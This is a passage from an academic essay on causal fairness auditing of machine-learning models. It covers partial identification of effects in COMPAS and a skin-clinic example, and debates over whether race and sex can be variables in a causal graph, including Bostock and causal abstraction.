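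Developers can also build a model around the parts of the graph they know. In simulations with ten variables, *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) reports an average unfairness of 0.264 for a predictor that used every variable and 0.203 for one without the sensitive attribute. Two predictors designed for a partly known graph, which the researchers learned with GES, scored 0.084 and 0.079. Results varied widely between simulations, with standard deviations larger than the averages. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) reduces how much developers need to know by grouping variables into clusters and learning the arrows between clusters.

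### Bounds instead of a single answer

Partial identification reports every value of an effect that fits the data and the assumptions. The range can be very wide. Suppose that the clinic's auditor allows any hidden confounder at all. Half of the patients are older, and 30% of them have a melanoma. Nobody knows how many of the younger half would have one if they were older, so the rate with everyone older could lie anywhere between 0.15 and 0.65. The same reasoning gives a range of 0.05 to 0.55 with everyone younger. The effect of age must then lie between

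0.15 − 0.55 = −0.40 and 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60

The range includes both 0.2 and zero. If the auditor assumes that ageing never prevents a melanoma, the range narrows to between 0 and 0.60.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a method for calculating such ranges for direct, indirect and spurious effects. The method learns possible graphs with FCI and discards those that contradict background knowledge. For each remaining graph, it samples many sets of equations and exogenous distributions that fit the data, calculates the effect under each, and reports the range containing 95% of the results. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the ranges contained the true values of all three effects.

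African-American defendants received COMPAS scores above 5 on the ten-point scale 25 percentage points more often than other defendants. The estimated spurious effect of race was between 23.5 and 27.7 percentage points, so it accounted for the whole gap. The direct and indirect effects were exactly zero.

Those zeros come from Rho and colleagues' graph, which contains no directed path from race to the score. Plečko and Bareinboim's graph for COMPAS allows race to influence the score both directly and through prior offences. A court that accepted the first graph would conclude that race had no causal effect on the scores, whereas the second leaves that question open.

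The narrow range for race allows for hidden confounders and unknown equations, but not for an error in the graph, since background knowledge had left only one candidate graph. The graph allowed more routes for age, and the range for the spurious effect ran from −0.26 to 0.32, so even the effect's direction was uncertain. Rho and colleagues argue that a spurious effect on an algorithm's output should still count as unfair, particularly when nobody knows all the variables along the path, so they do not treat the absence of a causal path as proof that COMPAS is fair.

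### Openness and authority

Replacing a causal graph with a statistical metric does not avoid causal assumptions, according to Jones and Glocker. They argue that every metric and every method of reducing bias already depends on such assumptions, including ethical ones about which paths to preserve. For example, someone who requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups implicitly assumes something about why the groups differ. A graph makes these assumptions visible, so a dermatologist can object that an arrow from age to melanoma is missing.

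This is a good reason to draw a graph, but it does not make any particular graph credible. Zanna and colleagues worry that organisations give causal explanations more authority than the evidence supports. GES found no directed path from race to income in the census data. An analyst might accurately report that the algorithm found no such path among the recorded variables, and a manager might shorten this to "race does not affect income". The shorter version omits that the result depends on the algorithm and excludes unrecorded variables, such as inherited wealth and discrimination.

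In Ghai and Mueller's user study, people trusted a tool that let them edit the causal graph significantly more than an automated one. Ghai and Mueller had expected this, partly because earlier research found that people trust a system more if they can adjust it, even when their adjustments make it less accurate. Trust that comes from being able to edit the graph is therefore not evidence that the graph is right.

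Zanna and colleagues propose that a "Causal Card" accompany each claim. It would list the assumptions and known omissions, record whether the finding holds under other plausible graphs, and classify it as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. They also want "unresolved" to count as a legitimate audit result. The card would help only if its readers had the expertise and power to challenge it, but it would at least make the manager's summary harder to defend.

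On balance, it is better to draw the graph, because hiding the assumptions would not make them safer. But a critic can dispute only what the graph shows, and the assumptions that matter most are often the arrows and variables it leaves out. An auditor who reports an effect should therefore also say which missing arrow, if added, would change that effect most.

### Claims that need little of the graph

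Many conclusions about a trained model hold even if the account of where its data came from is wrong. An auditor can measure how a pen mark affects a classifier's output by adding one to a photograph and running the classifier again, as long as the edit changes nothing else. The auditor does not need to know whether age, recruitment or selection produced the melanoma gap. Similarly, developers who train one network on images with patches and another on the same images without them can attribute a systematic difference between the networks to the patches, if the training was otherwise the same.

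The conditional dependence test requires more assumptions about the causal graph, because the label must account for every other connection between the bias variable and the prediction. Counterfactual fairness, the indirect and spurious effects, and predictions about how a model will perform at a new clinic require still more. These depend on how the variables influence one another outside the model, where the auditor usually cannot experiment.

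Estimating the exact size of an effect also tends to require a more accurate graph than making comparisons does. *CAFÉ* (2025) describes a method for testing whether a model has forgotten data that its developers tried to remove. When the researchers randomly corrupted between 5% and 20% of the causal graph, the score for how well the method ranked the audited models never fell below 0.89, compared with 0.936 and 0.951 for the correct graphs of the two systems studied. However, the error in the estimated effects roughly doubled at 20% corruption.

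For the skin clinic's model, which uses age and pen marks, the choice between two causal graphs changes the explanation of why older patients have more marks, but not the description of how the model uses its inputs. The model's average score is 0.20 higher for older patients. Averaged over the two possible orders, the direct effect of age is 0.138 and the indirect effect through the marks is 0.062. If the recruitment site, rather than age, causes the melanoma gap, the direct effect is still 0.138, because an auditor can measure it by changing the age that the model receives and leaving the marks alone. The remaining 0.062 becomes spurious, because ageing would no longer make a melanoma, or a mark, more likely.

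## Whether race, sex and image features can be variables in a causal graph

Even if every arrow in a causal graph is correct, conclusions drawn from it can be meaningless if nobody can change its variables separately. An auditor can easily change only the age that the skin clinic's model receives, but it is less clear what it would mean to change someone's race or sex and nothing else.

### Modularity

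Modularity, which Wang and colleagues call autonomy, requires that one equation can change while the others stay the same. The change can still affect variables further along the arrows. If ageing causes melanoma, making patients older gives more of them melanomas but does not change the rule by which doctors mark melanomas.

Some variables cannot meet this requirement even in principle. Suppose someone adds each patient's age in years to the clinic's graph and draws an arrow from it to the age-group variable A, with the equation "A = 1 if years > 60". Nobody can move a 72-year-old into the younger group while she remains 72, because the older group is defined as patients over 60. A clerk could type 0 in her record, but that would change only the record. Her age in years constitutes her membership of the group rather than causing it, even though the equation has the same form as a causal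 one.

### The constitutive objection

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that many supposed effects of race and sex are part of what makes these categories what they are. They begin with religion, where a graph might contain arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible. If these arrows were separate mechanisms, every Catholic could switch from Mass to a Saturday synagogue service without changing Catholicism or its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider this absurd, because the practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is.

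They apply the same reasoning to the Berkeley admissions data, where the usual graph has an arrow from sex to department choice. They write that mathematics is a "male-y thing" in our society, and that such associations are part of what it means to be a man or a woman. Changing sex while holding the department fixed therefore does not separate sex from something outside it.

An address can raise the same problem. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes several theories of race, including one in which housing and employment conditions are part of race, along with appearance and ancestry. On that theory, a lender that rejects everyone from a segregated district is responding to part of race, not to an effect or a correlate of it.

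Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend their view by asking why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally and unfairly, but the rejections would not resemble sex discrimination unless earlobes also affected how people were educated, employed and treated elsewhere. The "indirect effects" of sex therefore help explain why the direct effect is wrong, and a method that separates them leaves out the reason for measuring either. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, had already argued that calling an action discrimination both describes and evaluates it, so nobody can detect discrimination from a causal relation alone.

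The earlobe example shows that social patterns matter to whether discrimination is wrong, but not that they must be part of the variable. One could hold that sex is a bodily trait and that facts about society make it wrong for employers to act on it. Similarly, someone who defines race only by appearance and ancestry can treat a person's address as an ordinary effect of race.

The objection is also stronger against some counterfactuals than others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that it is easy to imagine one Catholic who skips Mass. Similarly, a single woman who applies to a mathematics department does not change what it means to be a woman. But if men and women had always applied to mathematics equally, sex might mean something different, so there is little reason to expect it to have the same effect on admissions as it does now.

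### What stays fixed when race or sex changes

Counterfactual fairness requires comparing a real person with a version of that person who has a different race or sex. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race could give meaning to a claim such as "if Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission".

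Kasirzadeh and Smart consider three theories of race. Sceptics deny that races exist, so there would be nothing to vary. Social constructivists hold that history and power created racial categories, and keep the concept in order to fight injustice. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that race in this sense cannot be varied apart from that purpose. The third theory, that race is a set of biological attributes, would suit the mathematics, but they reject it as scientifically outdated.

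The argument against the constructivist option is hasty. Citizenship is also a social creation, yet it is fairly clear what would be different if a particular person did not have it. The other concern is harder to answer. A counterfactual depends on which imagined worlds count as most similar to the real one, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

The United States Supreme Court faced such a disagreement in *Bostock* (2020), a case that Mossé and colleagues discuss. An employer had fired a man for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men and found sex discrimination, because she would have kept her job. The dissenting justices compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Each side believed it had changed only the employee's sex, but the majority held fixed the sex of the people he was attracted to, while the dissenters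 held fixed his sexual orientation.

Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend that developers state which theory of race they adopted, whom they consulted about it, and why the features they hold fixed should stay fixed. Stating such assumptions would have shown where the two sides in *Bostock* differed, though it would not have settled the case.

### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

One reply is to study perceived race. In a 2004 experiment, researchers sent employers résumés to which they had randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names. Applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more invitations to interview and benefited more from better qualifications. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* mentions a medical version, in which researchers assign a race to fictitious patients and compare clinicians' diagnoses.

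Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, describe the effect of perceived race as the predominant definition of the effect of race in research on causal inference. This definition allows a clear intervention, because anyone can replace one name with another. The same intervention works equally well on a language model that screens applications.

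The reply leaves out everything that happened before the employer read the application. If race affected an applicant's schooling, both versions of the résumé contain the result. Mossé and colleagues add that perception also has a modularity problem. They cite evidence that a name suggesting a race changes how readers interpret the applicant's university, home town and work experience, even when the wording of those lines stays the same.

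### Race as a bundle

VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions adjusting for confounding*, offer two ways to interpret a statistical estimate of race's effect. Under the first, the estimate measures how much of a gap between racial groups would remain if their socioeconomic conditions were the same. In their *Rejoinder* (2014) to commentators, they explain that this interpretation avoids imagining an intervention on race itself. They also note that it depends on whether the analysis adjusts for conditions early or later in life.

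The second interpretation treats the effect of race as the joint effect of physical appearance (such as skin colour), the parents' appearance, genetic background and cultural context. VanderWeele and Robinson call this stronger because it assumes that each of these components could in principle change, and that researchers have adequately controlled for confounding.

Both interpretations replace an obscure question with questions about things that can vary. But a bundle of components may not have a single effect. Suppose an employer invites 12% of applicants who have a white-sounding name and a degree from a mostly white university. Changing the name alone lowers the rate to 9%, changing the university alone lowers it to 11%, and changing both lowers it to 6%. The "effect of race" is then 3, 1 or 6 percentage points, depending on which components the researcher changes.

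The first interpretation is useful to a government that wants to know how reducing poverty would affect a health gap. But the constitutive objection applies most strongly to large-scale counterfactuals like this one, since race might mean something different in a society without those economic differences.

### Race as a summary of its constituents

Mossé and colleagues accept that race may partly consist of social facts, and argue that it can still be a cause. Their solution uses two causal models, a detailed one that contains variables such as a person's name, appearance and education, and a simpler one that contains race. A mapping between the models specifies which combinations of details make up each race.

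They explain the idea with a bird trained to peck at anything red. A detailed model uses the shades crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, while a simpler one uses only red and blue. Changing an object from red to blue necessarily changes its shade, so a single graph containing both colour and shade would violate modularity. Putting them in separate models avoids this problem. If every change from a red shade to a blue one has the same effect on the bird, the simpler model gives correct answers, and the mapping from the detailed model to the simpler one is "causally consistent".

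For the résumé experiment, consistency would mean that

P(invitation | do(race 1)) − P(invitation | do(race 2)) = P(invitation | do(résumé 1)) − P(invitation | do(résumé 2))

where the two résumés differ only in the name. The experiment would then measure an effect of race itself, even if names are part of what race is.

This preserves the ordinary claim that race caused worse treatment, but only by assuming that the effects are equal. Mossé and colleagues note that replacing "Harvard" with "Howard", a historically Black university, might have a different effect from replacing "Greg" with "Jamal". The employer in the bundle example would fail the test for this reason. Mossé and colleagues allow for approximate consistency, but someone then has to decide how to combine the different effects, which they consider partly a moral decision. They also leave open whether any mapping would work across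 many settings.

Their framework separates two questions that people can confuse when they say a woman was treated worse "because of her race". The first is whether she would have been treated better if she had belonged to another race as society now defines it, and the second is whether she would have been treated better if society had defined the races differently. The second is close to what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want to ask, and the framework can express it by changing the mapping.

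### Race as a recorded label

An auditor can also let A stand only for an entry in a dataset. If a model takes "race" as an input, the auditor can change that field, leave every other field alone and run the model again. This intervention is exact regardless of what race is. The direct effect of age in the clinic case is a finding of this kind.

Treating race as a recorded label limits the finding to that label. In the chest X-ray data that Jones and Glocker describe, "race" divides patients into White and Non-White. The high scores for predicting race from an X-ray therefore show that the image contains information about which category someone assigned to the patient. Another hospital might define the categories differently, or ask patients instead of staff. The label also doesn't show how race shaped the other inputs, so an auditor who measures only the label's effect cannot divide the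 rest of a gap into indirect and spurious parts. Recorded race would have no effect in a lender's model with no race field, even if the model rejected everyone from a segregated district.

### Hidden features in images and text

Image features can be just as hard to separate. The division of an image into features due to the condition (X_D) and features due to a sensitive attribute (X_A) is an assumption, and the pixels are not labelled as one or the other.

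Suppose skin photographs vary in two ways: the darkness of the lesion, s, and the darkness of the surrounding skin, t. Both are measured from their averages, and they are independent, with the same bell-shaped distribution. Now define

u = (s + t)/√2 and v = (s − t)/√2

Here u is the overall darkness of the photograph and v is the contrast between lesion and skin. They are also independent and have the same distribution as s and t. Since s and t can be calculated from u and v, any process that produces the photographs from one pair can be rewritten to use the other, so no number of unlabelled photographs could show which pair contains the "real" features.

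If a classifier scores lesions by their contrast with the skin, darkening the skin changes the score when the auditor holds the lesion's darkness fixed, but not when the auditor holds the contrast fixed. Whether the classifier "uses skin colour" therefore depends on what the auditor holds fixed, as in *Bostock*.

Labels can help if the auditor makes further assumptions. If the disease darkens the lesion and never affects the surrounding skin, then t is the feature that stays the same when the disease is present, which rules out u and v. But some diseases also redden the skin around a lesion, and the same disease may look different on dark and light skin.

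Jones and Glocker acknowledge that recovering the condition's features from data is "not possible without reasonably strong assumptions". Their proof about fair representations assumes these features have already been separated from the others.

Kavak and colleagues penalise dependence on recorded bias variables, which avoids dividing the image. If a confounder was not recorded, they consider their criterion the best available approximation, assuming the image contains no valid proxy for that confounder. If it does contain one, other methods might recover more.

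In text, too, one feature can be part of another. A review's positive tone consists partly of its enthusiastic adjectives, so the tone does not cause them. An auditor cannot make the review negative without changing some of its words. Many different rewrites would work, and a model might respond differently to each, so "the effect of tone" is well defined only if the rewrites have similar effects.

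### Measured stand-ins

Even when a feature is clear, an auditor may have only a rough measurement of it. Reimers and colleagues, for example, measured skin colour from a corner square of only ten by ten pixels. They excluded images in which the square was black, then reduced the colours in the remaining squares to a single number that captured their main direction of variation. In the examples they looked at, low values tended to go with light skin.

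With lighting as a second cause of that number, the graph is

skin colour → corner measurement ← lighting

Suppose lighting varies independently of skin colour and accounts for three quarters of the variation in the measurement, with skin colour accounting for the rest. A classifier whose score followed lighting exactly would have an r² of 0.75 with the measurement, compared with only 0.25 for one whose score followed skin colour exactly. The test could then flag a classifier that ignored skin colour, and might miss one that used it.

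The majority vote that 14 of the 23 outputs used skin colour is therefore evidence that, after accounting for the diagnosis, those outputs are still related to something visible in the corner of the photograph. This evidence applies only to photographs without a black corner, which may come disproportionately from certain cameras. It does not by itself show that the classifiers treat racial groups differently, because skin colour varies widely within any racial group.

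A stand-in can also make a reassuring result less reassuring. Dermatologists judge a lesion's border by dividing it into eight segments and counting how many end abruptly. Reimers and colleagues instead calculated

4π × area / perimeter²

which is 1 for a circle and lower for an irregular outline. A perfectly round lesion scores 1 whether its edge is sharp or blurred. All nine melanoma models appeared to use this measure, but that leaves open whether they respond to the abrupt edges that dermatologists look for.
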